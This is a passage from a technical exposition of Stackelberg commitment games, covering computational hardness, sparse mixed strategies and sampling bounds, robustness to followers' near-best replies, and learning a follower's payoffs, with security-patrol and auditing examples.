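Letchford's proof uses the knapsack problem, the NP-hard problem of finding the most valuable set of items whose total weight does not exceed a limit W. In the corresponding game, the follower can stop or continue. If he stops, the leader gets 0 and the follower gets −W. If he continues, chance picks one of N items with equal probability.

Suppose the item picked has value v and weight w. If the follower accepts, the leader gets Nv and he gets −Nw. If he refuses, the leader can either punish him, which gives him −Nw and her 0, or not punish him, which gives both of them 0.

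He accepts only if she is certain to punish a refusal, because he then loses the same amount either way and breaks the tie in her favour. If she punished with probability 0.99, he would refuse, and the threat would make continuing less attractive to him without gaining her anything. So for each item she commits to punishing a refusal either always or never. Averaged over the chance move, she gets the total value of the items for which she always punishes, and he loses their total weight. He continues only if that weight is at most W, so finding her best commitment means solving the knapsack problem.

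With W = 7 and three items, for example:

| Item | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |

Item 3 has the most value per unit of weight, but choosing it leaves no room for another item, so she gets 7. Items 1 and 2 together give her 9, the optimum.

The chance move makes the follower's decision to continue depend on all of the leader's threats together. Without it, he would know which item he was heading for, and her threats about the others would not affect him. In games with simultaneous moves, the leader can create this randomness herself. Bošanský and colleagues built a game in which she must choose among N actions with equal probability, because the follower would bet on any action she used more often.

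Signals make the knapsack game easy because they let the leader choose a fraction of an item. She can recommend accepting item 1 with probability ⅔ and punish a refusal only when she has made that recommendation. If she also always recommends accepting item 3, the follower's expected loss is 5 + ⅔ × 3 = 7, so he continues, and she gets 7 + ⅔ × 4 = 9⅔. She can find the optimum by taking items in order of value per unit of weight until she reaches the limit.

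Even without signals, the leader can get close to her optimum in games with turns and chance moves. Bošanský and colleagues give an algorithm that rounds her payoffs to multiples of a small unit and records, for each part of the tree, the most she can offer the follower while securing each rounded payoff. The algorithm keeps the follower's payoffs exact, because even a slight error in them could make it predict the wrong move. The running time needed to get within ε of the optimum grows with 1/ε³ for behaviour strategies and 1/ε² for pure ones. They conjecture that no such algorithm exists for games with simultaneous moves.

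### Stochastic games

In a stochastic game, the players move between states, each with its own payoff table. Their actions determine their payoffs in the current round and the probability of each possible next state. Later payoffs usually count for less. Play can return to the same state many times, and the leader may want to act differently there depending on what happened earlier. For example, a shopkeeper might give credit only to a customer who paid last time. The follower's best reply can also depend on the entire history, as *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) points out.

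A strategy that ignores history is simpler to describe, but Letchford shows that finding the leader's best one is NP-hard, with or without signals. The proof encodes a logical formula as a game with a state for each clause and each variable. The leader's action in a variable's state sets it to true or false, and because she ignores history, she has to use the same setting for every clause that leads there. If she could remember which clause came before, she could set the variable to true for one clause and false for another, and the proof would fail. Adding enough idle rounds before each variable's state makes her forget the clause, so the problem is also NP-hard for any fixed length of memory.

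The problem is still NP-hard with unlimited memory and no signals, as the knapsack game shows. When signals are allowed, *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) approximates the optimum by dropping the leader's incentive constraints from an existing algorithm for correlated equilibria. *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (2024) gives an efficient method for games in which the players take turns.

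## A leader limited to a few pure strategies

In the games so far, the leader could mix as many pure strategies as the optimum required. In practice, she may prefer to mix only a few. *The Price of Usability* (Mc Carthy, Laan and colleagues, 2018) points out that each pure strategy in an airport's screening plan is a separate security protocol. Staff have to learn all of them, and people who handle many complicated procedures make mistakes that an attacker can exploit. The US Coast Guard limited the number of patrols it mixed for the Staten Island ferry to avoid overloading its boat operators. In other settings, each extra pure strategy costs money, for instance when it requires an air-defence battery at another site.

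A k-sparse commitment is a mixture that uses at most k pure strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who may use only one action gets −1, and one who may use all three gets 0. If she may use two, her best commitment is to play rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3. The follower then does equally well with paper or scissors, and the leader gets −1/3.

A leader with this limit would rather move second, because at least one of her three actions would give her 0 or more against any mixture her opponent committed to. As Afiouni and colleagues note, the minimax theorem no longer holds once one player's support is limited. A mixed commitment is also no longer guaranteed to give the leader at least her Nash equilibrium payoff, because her equilibrium mixture may use more than k strategies.

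### Sampling from the optimal mixture

In a large zero-sum game, the leader can often drop most of the pure strategies in her optimal mixture and lose little of her guaranteed payoff. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and her optimal mixture guarantees her v. She draws k pure strategies at random from this mixture, allowing repeats, and commits to playing each draw with probability 1/k.

1. Against any one reply, each draw gives her a payoff between 0 and 1 whose expected value is at least v.
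2. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, the k payoffs average v − ε or less with probability at most e^(−2kε²).
3. The follower has |T| replies, so the expected number of replies that hold her to v − ε or less is at most |T|e^(−2kε²).
4. If k is more than ln|T| / (2ε²), this expected number is below 1. In any particular sample the number of such replies is a whole number, so in at least one sample it is 0.

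That sample guarantees her more than v − ε. Althöfer published this result in *On sparse approximations to randomized strategies and convex combinations* (1994), and Lipton and Young found it independently in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*.

The number of draws does not depend on how many pure strategies the leader has, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of replies. The last row of this table is the earlier road network with 20 junctions, where ε is a fraction of the range of payoffs:

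| Follower's replies | Draws for ε = 0.1 | Draws for ε = 0.05 | General limit, min(\|S\|, \|T\|) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 346 | 1,382 | 1,000 or less |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 2,764 | 1,000,000 or less |
| 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2,167 | 8,667 | about 2 billion |

When the follower has 1,000 replies, some exactly optimal mixture uses at most 1,000 strategies. Sampling improves on that limit at ε = 0.1 but not at ε = 0.05. On the road network, a mixture of a few thousand allocations does nearly as well as any mixture of the 2 billion.

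A leader who knows her optimal mixture can find a good sample by trial and error. With 1,000 replies and ε = 0.1, raising the number of draws from 346 to 381 makes at least half of all samples good enough. She can check a sample by averaging its payoffs against each reply. If she does not know the optimal mixture, she can build the list one pure strategy at a time. At each step, she gives more weight to the replies against which her list does badly, then adds the pure strategy that does best against the weighted replies. algnotes' *Sparse strategies for zero-sum matrix games* derives an algorithm that finds sparse, approximately optimal mixtures from the payoff table.

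Sparse mixtures are also useful in proofs about games too large to write down. *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (2026) restates the bound because describing an exact optimal mixture in its games could take exponentially many variables, and a sparse mixture needs few enough for the algorithm to handle.

### How good the sampling bound is

In many games a leader needs far fewer pure strategies than the bound. In the hiding game with a million places, she needs only 100 places to get within 0.01 of the optimum, whereas the bound is 69,078 random draws. Some of those draws would also be wasted, because they would repeat places already on her list.

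In other games, the number of rows the leader needs grows at least logarithmically with |T|, the number of replies the follower has. Suppose she has 20 rows and the follower picks any 10 of them. She gets 0 if her row is among his 10 and 1 otherwise. If she mixes all 20 rows evenly, she gets ½. If she uses 10 rows or fewer, he can pick all of them and she gets 0. In general, if she has 2m rows and he picks m, she needs to use more than m rows to get more than 0. Since |T| is less than 4ᵐ, she needs more than log₄|T| rows.

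*On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* proves a lower bound that also covers the dependence on ε. To get within a factor of 1 + ε of a game's value v, a player may need a support of size proportional to ln|T| / (vε²), if the table is large enough. Sampling gives a support of that size, up to a constant factor.

Because v is in the denominator, it is harder to guarantee a payoff within a given percentage of the optimum than within a fixed amount of it. Suppose the leader can search one of n places for a hidden follower. If she never searches one of them, the follower can hide there, which lowers her payoff by only 1/n, but that is all of it. *Solving Zero-Sum Games Using Best-Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* also gives games with n strategies per player in which a mixture within a small percentage of the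 optimum needs a support that grows in proportion to n.

### Why sampling fails when interests differ

In a general game, a small change in the leader's probabilities can lower her payoff a great deal if it makes the follower switch to another reply, whereas in a zero-sum game her payoff changes only slightly even if he switches. A switch is most likely at the optimal commitment because, as Bulinski and colleagues showed, a mixed optimum almost always leaves the follower another reply that is equally good for him but worse for her.

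In Conitzer and Sandholm's two-by-two game, an even mixture of Top and Bottom gives the leader 3.5. If she draws 101 rows from this mixture, Top outnumbers Bottom in half of all samples. In those samples the follower plays Left, and the leader gets at most 2. More draws do not help, because the sample is still about equally likely to fall on either side of the tie. In this game, though, she can discard the bad samples, and one with 51 Bottoms and 50 Tops gives her about 3.495.

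In the deterrence game, a small sample of checks doesn't deter theft. With 1,000 accounts, the zero-sum formula at ε = 0.1 gives 346 checks. That leaves at least 654 accounts unguarded, so the employee steals from one of them and the auditor gets 0 instead of 1. She needs all 1,000 checks, and the employee has 1,001 replies, so no bound logarithmic in the number of replies can hold for general games.

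*Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* (Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, 2003) extended sampling to general games, but for approximate Nash equilibria. It proved that if both players have n strategies and payoffs between 0 and 1, a sample of 12 ln n / ε² strategies for each player is enough to form an ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies.

This does not help a leader whose follower takes even small gains. Suppose the auditor always checks account 1 and the employee abstains. The employee could gain 1 by stealing from another account. His payoffs range from −1,999 to 1, so scaling them to an interval of length 1 reduces this gain to 0.0005. These strategies therefore form a very accurate approximate equilibrium, but an employee who plays a best reply will steal.

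Lipton and colleagues also considered players who can sign a treaty that binds both of them. For any pair of mixed strategies, each player can replace their own with a sample of 5/ε² pure strategies, and both payoffs stay within ε of their original values. At ε = 0.1 this is 500 strategies each, whatever the size of the payoff table. The logarithm disappears because the treaty binds the follower, so the sample doesn't have to rule out the follower's other replies.

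### Sampling with a margin

A Stackelberg follower is free to change his reply, so when the leader replaces her mixture with a small sample of its pure strategies, she must make sure that his best reply stays the same. She can do this if she starts from a mixture against which that reply is better for him than any other by a margin.

Suppose both players' payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and that against the leader's mixture the intended reply t beats every other reply by at least ε. She draws k pure strategies from this mixture. For an alternative t′, each draw s contributes b(s, t) − b(s, t′) to the follower's comparison. This number lies between −1 and 1 and has a mean of at least ε. The interval is twice as wide as before, so Hoeffding's inequality now gives a weaker bound: the sample's average is 0 or less with probability at most

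e^(−kε²/2).

The follower has |T| − 1 alternatives, and each could go wrong in this way. The leader's own payoff from t could also fall by ε or more, which has probability at most e^(−2kε²). This is smaller than e^(−kε²/2). The probability that anything goes wrong is therefore at most |T|e^(−kε²/2), which is less than 1 if

k > 2 ln|T| / ε².

Some sample of this size therefore keeps t as the follower's only best reply and lowers the leader's payoff by less than ε. She also loses some payoff before sampling, when she moves away from her optimal commitment to create the margin.

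The formula requires four times as many draws as in a zero-sum game. With 1,000 replies, the leader needs 346 draws for a margin of 0.2, but 1,382 for a margin of 0.1, which again saves nothing. With a million replies, she needs 2,764 draws for a margin of 0.1.

In the deterrence game with n accounts, the largest margin after scaling is 1/(2n), or 0.05 when there are ten accounts. For that margin, the formula gives 1,919 draws, far more than the auditor's ten pure strategies. Sampling is useful only if the margin stays large as the game grows.

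Some games have an exactly optimal commitment with small support even without a margin. Suppose the follower cares about only two features of the leader's plans, such as price and delay, and his payoff from each reply is a weighted sum of the two. Mixtures with the same average price and delay then give him the same expected payoff from each reply, so the leader can choose whichever of them gives her the most from his intended reply. Finding it is a linear program with three equations, one for each average and one making the probabilities sum to 1, so a corner solution uses at most three plans, however many replies the follower has.

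The follower's payoff matrix has rank 2. Lipton and colleagues proved the corresponding result for equilibria: if the opponent's payoff matrix has rank r, a player can replace her equilibrium strategy with one that uses at most r + 1 pure strategies.

### Finding the best k strategies

Sampling gives a guarantee, but a leader who can use only five pure strategies wants the best five. If she knows which ones to use, she can quickly find the probabilities with the usual linear programs. Choosing them is hard. There are about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 20 pure strategies from 80.

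A patrol game shows why no fast method is likely to exist. The leader picks a route from a list, and the attacker picks a site. She gets 1 if the site is on her route and 0 otherwise. A leader who may mix only k routes can guarantee more than 0 only if those routes together cover every site. When they do, mixing them evenly gives her at least 1/k.

The set-cover problem, deciding whether k sets from a collection cover every element, is NP-hard. Deciding whether a k-sparse commitment can guarantee the leader anything is therefore NP-hard too, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee her a fixed fraction of the best k-sparse payoff unless P equals NP. Without the limit, a single linear program solves the game. Mc Carthy and colleagues proved that the limit can make zero-sum games NP-hard even when they are solvable in polynomial time without it.

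Linear programming no longer applies when the leader can mix at most k pure strategies, because it needs a set of options that contains every average of its members. An even mixture of two commitments that each use k strategies may use as many as 2k.

The hardness depends on k growing with the game. For k = 3 and 80 rows, there are only 82,160 sets of three rows to try. With k = 1, the leader can check each row, unless she has too many to list. The robotaxi firm studied by Caragiannis and colleagues has too many, which is why finding its best fixed assignment is NP-hard.

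For moderate k, Afiouni and colleagues use a mixed-integer program. In a zero-sum game, it has a switch z(s) for each row, equal to 1 if the leader may use the row and 0 if not:

maximise g

subject to

g ≤ Σₛ x(s) a(s, t) for every t in T,

Σₛ x(s) = 1,

Σₛ z(s) ≤ k,

0 ≤ x(s) ≤ z(s) for every s in S,

with every z equal to 0 or 1.

The variable g is the payoff the leader can guarantee. In a general game, she adds the switches to the linear program for each follower reply, solves all |T| resulting programs and keeps the best solution.

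As with DOBSS, the solver first allows fractional switches to get an upper bound, but here that bound is weak. The solver can set each z(s) equal to x(s), and the switches then add up to 1, so the limit of k has no effect and the bound is the unrestricted optimum. The solver has to fix many switches before the bound falls.

If the follower has too many replies to list, Afiouni and colleagues add the follower's best replies one at a time, as in the double-oracle method, and recompute the best k-sparse commitment after each addition.

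Using one switch per pure strategy is impractical when the leader has too many of them. Suppose each pure strategy is a path through a street network. The program can instead describe k paths, with a switch z(i, e) that records whether path i uses street e and a probability p(i) for each path. With k = 3 and 100 streets, the program needs 300 of these switches, however many paths the network contains.

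The program then needs the product y(i, e) = p(i)z(i, e), which is not linear. It can enforce the product with four linear constraints:

y(i, e) ≥ 0, y(i, e) ≤ p(i), y(i, e) ≤ z(i, e) and y(i, e) ≥ p(i) + z(i, e) − 1.

If the switch is 0, these force y(i, e) to be 0. If it is 1, they force y(i, e) to equal p(i).

A leader may also want to limit something other than the number of pure strategies. For example, an agency that must build a command post wherever a patrol begins would limit the number of starting points but allow any number of paths from each. Afiouni and colleagues model this with a binary variable for each starting point, which must equal 1 if the leader uses any path from that point.

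### Why adding strategies one at a time can fail

A simpler approach would be to start with the best pure strategy and keep adding whichever one helps most. In the patrol game, suppose there are six sites and three routes: A covers sites 1, 2 and 3, B covers 4, 5 and 6, and C covers 1, 2, 4 and 5. Each route alone guarantees the leader 0, so she might start with C, which covers the most sites. Adding either A or B still leaves one site uncovered, so she still gets 0. The best pair is A and B, which gives her ½.

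Afiouni and colleagues proved that the best k-sparse commitments for different values of k may have no strategies in common. In their zero-sum games, the leader's strategies come in groups of two, three, four and so on, and the best k-sparse commitment mixes the strategies in the group of size k. Every increase in k therefore replaces the whole support. A method that generates strategies as it goes would need 54 of them to include the best commitments for every k from 2 to 10.

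An extra strategy can also help more than the previous one did, as in those games. In the game where the follower picks 10 of 20 rows, the leader gets 0 for every k up to 10 and then 1/11 at k = 11. A program that added rows one at a time and stopped when a new row didn't help would stop after the first row.

Cutting a large optimal mixture down to a few strategies is no more reliable than building up a small one. For their airport problem, Mc Carthy and colleagues computed an unrestricted mixture, kept its top k strategies and found the best probabilities for those. On average, the results were about 30% worse than from methods that searched for k strategies directly. In the worst case, the defender's losses were about twice those of the unrestricted optimum.

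### How much a short list costs in experiments

Afiouni and colleagues tested their programs on random games with 20 to 80 pure strategies per player. They scaled payoffs so that the best pure commitment scores 0% and the unrestricted optimum scores 100%. A score of 90% means the leader keeps 90% of what she would gain from unrestricted mixing.

In zero-sum games with 80 strategies per player, the leader reached about 90% with a quarter of the equilibrium strategy's support. In general games of the same size, she needed 45% of the unrestricted optimum's support.

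They also built patrol games on the paths of a real university campus. A professor tries to catch a student who has stolen exam questions. Each follows a five-step path, and the professor catches the student if their paths share a segment. Three paths were enough for the professor to pass 90%. When the limit applied to starting points instead, four were almost as good as all eight.

| Campus game | Leader's score with k = 3 |
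|---|---|
| Both players' paths short enough to list | over 90% |
| Many paths for the leader, five to seven steps | over 90% |
| Many paths for the leader, eight steps | about 80% |
| Many paths for the follower, leader guards one junction | about 90% |
| About 16,000 paths for each player | about 80% in some games, less in others |

The scores for the larger games average only the instances that the solver finished within 12 hours, so they may not hold for the hardest ones. The fourth row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its games were in effect all the same. Lengthening the follower's paths gave him no strategic advantage, so the leader kept guarding the same junctions.

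In a third set of tests, the leader chose sites and types of air-defence batteries. The unrestricted optimum used fewer than 20 options, and about five were enough to do well. These games also had supports that changed completely with k and gains that rose with k, so neither effect is limited to games built to produce it.

The running time depended strongly on k. Random zero-sum games were hardest when k was between 20% and 80% of the equilibrium support, and the campus games when k was between 5 and 10. When k is small, there are few sets of strategies to choose from, and when it is large, many sets come close to the unrestricted optimum, which probably lets the solver stop early. Random general games were hardest when k was below 20% of the unrestricted support. Afiouni and colleagues compare this pattern to random logic problems, which also go abruptly from easy to hard and back as one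 parameter changes.

### What random games leave out

Random general games may make short lists look better than they are. Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, studied tables in which every payoff is an independent draw from between 0 and 1. The follower's reply to a row depends only on his own payoffs, so the leader's payoff from that row is simply a random number between 0 and 1. Her best pure commitment is the highest of |S| such numbers, which averages

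|S| / (|S| + 1).

With 80 rows this is 0.988. Mixing can then add at most 0.012 on average, because no payoff exceeds 1. They also proved that with a support of size proportional to ln|S|, the gap between her payoff and 1 is of the same order of magnitude as at the unrestricted optimum. She puts most of the probability on one row that is very good for her and uses the other rows in the support to correct the follower's reply.

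The calculation does not carry over directly to the random general games that Afiouni and colleagues used. Those games are less favourable to the leader, because her payoff and the follower's always have opposite signs. Still, the calculation shows that a score on their scale can represent a very small amount of payoff.

Krever and colleagues built more realistic games from public data. In one, rangers protect elephants in a national park in Cameroon, with targets based on tracking-collar data. In another, police protect infrastructure in Manhattan's Chinatown. When one patrol could cover several targets, the optimal commitments mixed 9 and 14 pure strategies. In versions with random payoffs or schedules, they mixed between 1 and 2 on average. In Chinatown, the defender lost at most 0.03 on average in the random versions, compared with 0.41 in the realistic game.

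In zero-sum games, by contrast, the realistic wildlife games needed only 40% to 70% of the support that random ones did. Tests on random games can therefore overestimate or underestimate the support a realistic game needs, so a leader who wants to know how much payoff she would lose under a limit has to test it on her own game.

### Equal probabilities

Mc Carthy and colleagues restrict the leader further. She makes a list of k pure strategies, with repeats allowed, and plays each entry with probability 1/k. A list of six then needs only the roll of a die. But all her probabilities have to be multiples of 1/k, which can cost her a lot when k is small:

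| k | Rock-paper-scissors, any probabilities | Rock-paper-scissors, equal | Software vendor, any probabilities | Software vendor, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.33 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 11 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.1 | −0.18 |

A longer list can lower the leader's payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, three entries give the exact optimum, but with four the leader has to repeat one action, and the follower exploits it. The vendor needs only two pure strategies, but she needs a list of ten to inspect exactly 10% of the time. With eleven entries, one inspection is slightly too few to deter the customer, so the vendor has to list two. Afiouni and colleagues proved that even in zero-sum games, the payoff can fall as k rises, and the list may have to be long to get near the optimum.

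In their experiments, optimal k-sparse commitments beat equal-probability commitments most clearly in general games and for small k. In patrol games with paths of five to seven steps, mixing over three paths scored over 95% with the best probabilities but less than 80% with equal ones.

In zero-sum games, equal probabilities are guaranteed to be good enough when the list is long. This follows from the sampling argument, because each sample is itself a list of strategies played with equal probability. Mc Carthy and colleagues derive a bound of 4 ln(1 + |T|) / ε² from the analysis of approximate equilibria by Lipton and colleagues. For 1,000 replies and ε = 0.1, the bound is 2,764 strategies. Their airport game is zero-sum, so Lipton and Young's bound of 346 also applies.

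The main benefit of equal probabilities is faster computation. In the airport game, a pure strategy specifies how many machines to run in each time window and how many passengers of each category to send to each team of machines. The attacker cares about the average number of passengers, which is calculated by multiplying each strategy's passenger numbers by its probability and adding the results. If both the numbers and the probabilities are unknown, the solver needs many extra on/off variables to handle the products. With k equally likely strategies, every probability is fixed at 1/k, so the averages are linear in the passenger numbers.

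On small instances with k = 3, the full program took 1,154 seconds and gave the defender a loss of 85.2. The version with equal probabilities took 0.2 seconds and gave a loss of 85.3. The full program could not solve larger instances. On larger instances based on a ten-hour day at one terminal of a large airport, the equal-probability version took 219 seconds with k = 4 and gave a loss of 1,258.8.

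Mc Carthy and colleagues also give a faster heuristic. It first allows fractional numbers of machines and passengers, then rounds the machine numbers into k different plans, treating these as equally likely. Finally, it rounds the passenger numbers and lets the probabilities vary again. The heuristic took 91 seconds on the large instances, and its loss was about 5% higher, at 1,315.8.

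## Followers who do not reply perfectly or are not fully known

Most of the calculations so far assume that the follower finds his exact best reply and breaks ties in the leader's favor. Real followers misjudge payoffs, see only some of the patrols or settle for a reply that is good enough. Even a tiny error can greatly reduce the payoff of a leader who mixes.

### Why a mixed optimum is almost always at a tie

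Bulinski and colleagues prove that if the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the optimal commitment is almost always unique, and either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. A commitment is unstable if the follower has another equally good reply that is worse for the leader. The proof uses the corners of the reply regions.

1. The reply regions depend only on the follower's payoffs, so the draw does not affect their corners. There are finitely many corners, and at least one of them is optimal.
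2. Two different corners give the leader exactly the same payoff only if a particular weighted sum of her payoffs is zero. This has probability 0, so the optimum is unique.
3. Suppose the optimum mixes several rows and the follower has only one best reply to it. Small changes in her mixture do not change his reply, so she can shift a little probability between two of these rows in either direction and stay in the same region. The optimum then lies between two other points of the region, which is impossible for a corner. So he must have at least two best replies.
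4. The leader's payoffs from two tied replies are also equal only with probability 0. He plays the one she prefers, so the other is worse for her.

In the earlier game with rows A, B and C, for example, the leader's optimal mixture of ½, ¼ and ¼ gives her a payoff of 5 only if the follower breaks a three-way tie in her favour.

A pure optimum can also be unstable if the follower's payoffs contain a tie, as in row C of that game, where X and Y both give him 2. If his payoffs are random too, no row contains a tie, so every pure commitment is stable.

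The theorem is compatible with von Stengel and Zamir's result that the leader's optimistic and pessimistic values are almost always equal. Their result covers what she can get by stopping just short of the tie, whereas instability is a property of the mixture at the tie. With rows A, B and C, she can secure 4.97 or 4.997 even if ties go against her, but the closer she gets to 5, the smaller the mistake that would make the follower switch.

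### Preparing for near-best replies

The leader could model the follower's mistakes in detail, for instance with a quantal-response model, in which he plays every reply with positive probability and better replies more often. Gan and colleagues assume only that the follower plays some reply that is less than δ worse for him than the best one. The leader prepares for whichever of these replies is worst for her.

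Write a(x, t) and b(x, t) for the two players' expected payoffs when she plays the mixture x and he replies with t. His near-best replies are

BR_δ(x) = { t in T : b(x, t) > max b(x, t′) − δ },

where the maximum is over all t′ in T. In a robust Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses x to

maximise the smallest a(x, t) over all t in BR_δ(x).

The same δ can cover several kinds of error. For example, if the follower misjudges each expected payoff by at most 0.05, the reply he picks is at most 0.1 worse than the best.

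Gan and colleagues count a reply as near-best only if it is less than δ worse than the follower's best reply, so the leader can rule a reply out by making it exactly δ worse. If replies exactly δ worse also counted, she would need a margin above δ, and her problem might have no solution because there is no smallest such margin. They proved that with their definition a solution exists in every game for every positive δ.

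With rows A, B and C, the leader makes X the only near-best reply if x(A) is at most 2x(B) − δ and at most 2x(C) − δ. Her best robust commitments for small δ are:

| δ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Leader's guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45, 0.275, 0.275 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.35, 0.325, 0.325 | 4.1 |

If she kept the original mixture, she could be sure of only 2.5, however small δ was.

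### How much robustness costs

The loss depends on how strongly the leader can make the follower prefer a given reply. The inducibility gap Δ is the largest number such that, for every follower reply, some leader mixture gives that reply a margin of at least Δ. The mixture can be different for each reply. (One formula in Gan and colleagues' paper reverses the maximum and the minimum, which would mean that no game with two or more replies had a positive gap.)

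Suppose both players' payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is less than Δ. Let x\* be the leader's ordinary optimal commitment and t the intended reply. By the definition of the gap, some mixture z gives t a margin of at least Δ. She commits to

(1 − δ/Δ) x\* + (δ/Δ) z.

Against x\*, reply t is at least as good for the follower as any other. Against z, it is better by at least Δ. Against the combination, it is therefore better by at least

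(1 − δ/Δ) × 0 + (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ,

so t is his only near-best reply. The leader still gets at least 1 − δ/Δ of her original payoff, and that payoff is at most 1, so she loses at most δ/Δ.

In the game with rows A, B and C, an even mixture of B and C gives X a margin of 1 and the leader a payoff of 2. If she moves a fraction δ of her probability to that mixture, she gets 5(1 − δ) + 2δ = 5 − 3δ, which matches the table. The general bound is much weaker here. She cannot give Y or Z a margin above ⅔, so the gap Δ is only ⅔. Her payoffs range from 0 to 8, so the bound allows a loss of 12δ, compared with the 3δ she actually loses. The proof uses only the margin of the intended reply, so that margin can replace Δ in the bound when it is larger.

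Once δ exceeds Δ, the leader's payoff can fall suddenly. In Conitzer and Sandholm's two-by-two game, Δ is 1, and the leader can guarantee 3.5 − δ/2 when δ is at most 1. For any larger δ, she cannot rule out Left, so her best guarantee is 2, from playing Top. In the deterrence game with n accounts, Δ is 1/(2n) after scaling. Checking all accounts equally already makes abstaining better for the follower by that margin, so the auditor keeps the full payoff until δ exceeds 1/(2n), then loses all of it.

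If the follower replies perfectly, the leader can delete from the payoff table any reply that is never best against any of her mixtures. If he makes mistakes, she has to keep it, because it may still be nearly best.

### When a few pure strategies are nearly enough

The leader can now create a margin at a known cost and then sample. Sampling from a mixture with margin ε needs slightly more than 2 ln|T| / ε² draws to keep the intended reply and lose less than ε. Creating the margin costs at most ε/Δ. In total she loses less than

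ε + ε/Δ.

The gap therefore determines how short her list of pure strategies can be. Suppose the follower has a million replies and she accepts a loss of 0.1:

| Inducibility gap Δ | Margin ε | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 11,053 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 24,868 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 334,336 |
| 0.05 | 0.0048 | 1,218,529 |

In the last row, sampling is no help, because some exactly optimal commitment uses at most a million pure strategies.

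If the leader also wants protection against errors of up to δ, she starts with a margin of δ + ε. The same number of draws then preserves a margin of δ, and her total loss is at most (δ + ε)/Δ + ε, provided δ + ε ≤ Δ.

The gap also explains why a short list works in the hiding game but not in the deterrence game. In the hiding game, the gap is 1 regardless of the number of places, because if the leader always hides in one place, searching there is better by 1 than searching anywhere else. In the deterrence game, the gap shrinks as the number of accounts grows.

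### Computing a robust commitment

If Δ is larger than δ, the leader can find a commitment within δ/Δ of the robust optimum by solving a few linear programs to compute x\* and z, then combining them. If Δ is small compared with δ, this guarantee is useless, and the follower may have several near-best replies whatever the leader commits to.

Gan and colleagues' exact algorithm checks every set of replies that could be the follower's near-best ones. For each set, it solves a linear program for every choice of the follower's best reply and the reply that is worst for the leader. The number of sets is exponential in |T|, the number of follower replies, so the algorithm is practical only when |T| is small.

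The support is still moderate, because some robust optimum uses at most 2|T| − 1 rows. Each program has at most |T| − 1 independent ties in the follower's comparisons and at most |T| − 1 in the leader's, so the bound follows from the same counting argument as for ordinary commitments.

Finding it is another matter. Gan and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to get within 1/(2|T|) of the robust optimum. They start from the exact-cover problem, which also made patrols with three-target schedules hard. Here k three-element sets from a collection must cover 3k elements. The leader has one row for each set, and the follower has three kinds of reply:

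- A safe reply always gives the leader 1/k.
- Each set has a reply that becomes near-best once she plays that set with more than a tiny probability. It gives her only the probability of that set.
- Each element has a reply that is near-best unless she covers the element with probability close to 1/k. It gives her 0.

To guarantee 1/k, the leader must play each set either almost never or with probability at least 1/k. At most k sets can have that much probability, and together they must cover all 3k elements. If an exact cover exists, she can guarantee 1/k by playing its sets with equal probability. Otherwise she can guarantee at most slightly more than 1/(2k). As in the Bayesian game built from independent sets, choosing the support is the hard part.

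Gan and colleagues also give a quasi-polynomial approximation scheme that comes within any fixed ε of the optimum. It runs in time roughly |S|^(ln(2|T|) / (2ε²)), so the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the number of replies. The scheme uses the uniform mixtures described earlier, which are lists of k equally likely entries. By the sampling argument, for every mixture, some uniform mixture gives the leader almost the same payoff against each reply.

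Checking only the uniform mixtures would not work. Two nearby mixtures give the leader similar payoffs if the follower replies the same way to both, but his near-best replies to them may differ. In the two-by-two game with δ = 0.1, her robust optimum is to play Bottom with probability 0.55, which guarantees her 3.45. With lists of two entries, she can play Bottom only with probability 0, ½ or 1, which guarantee her 2, 1.5 and 3 respectively.

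The scheme therefore searches the neighbourhood of each uniform mixture, which contains all mixtures that change the leader's payoff from every reply by at most ε. It sets a target payoff and marks a reply as bad if it would give the leader less than the target at the uniform mixture. It then uses linear programs to look for a mixture in the neighbourhood against which some acceptable reply is best for the follower and beats all the bad ones by at least δ. The scheme uses binary search to find the highest target it can reach.

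In the two-by-two game, with ε = 0.1 on the leader's original scale, the neighbourhood of the even mixture runs from p = 0.4 to p = 0.6. For a target of 3.5, Left is bad, and Right beats it by at least 0.1 for the follower when p is 0.55 or more. The program returns a p between 0.55 and 0.6, which guarantees the leader at least 3.4.

The scheme is mainly of theoretical interest. With 50 rows, 50 replies and ε = 0.1, each list has 231 entries, and the scheme must search around about 10⁵⁵ uniform mixtures. The exact algorithm would need fewer than 10¹⁸ linear programs, which is also too many to solve in practice. Gan and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for each fixed ε.

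### Learning an unknown follower's payoffs

A leader who does not know the follower's payoffs can try commitments and watch how he replies. Suppose the customer complies if the software vendor inspects at least 10% of the time, but she does not know this. She tries ½, ¼ and ⅛, and he complies each time. At 1/16 he cheats, so the threshold lies between 1/16 and ⅛. If she keeps halving the interval, after ten trials in all she knows that the threshold is between about 0.0996 and 0.1006. The simplest fraction in that interval is 1/10, and if she knows that his payoffs have few digits, she can conclude that this is the exact threshold.

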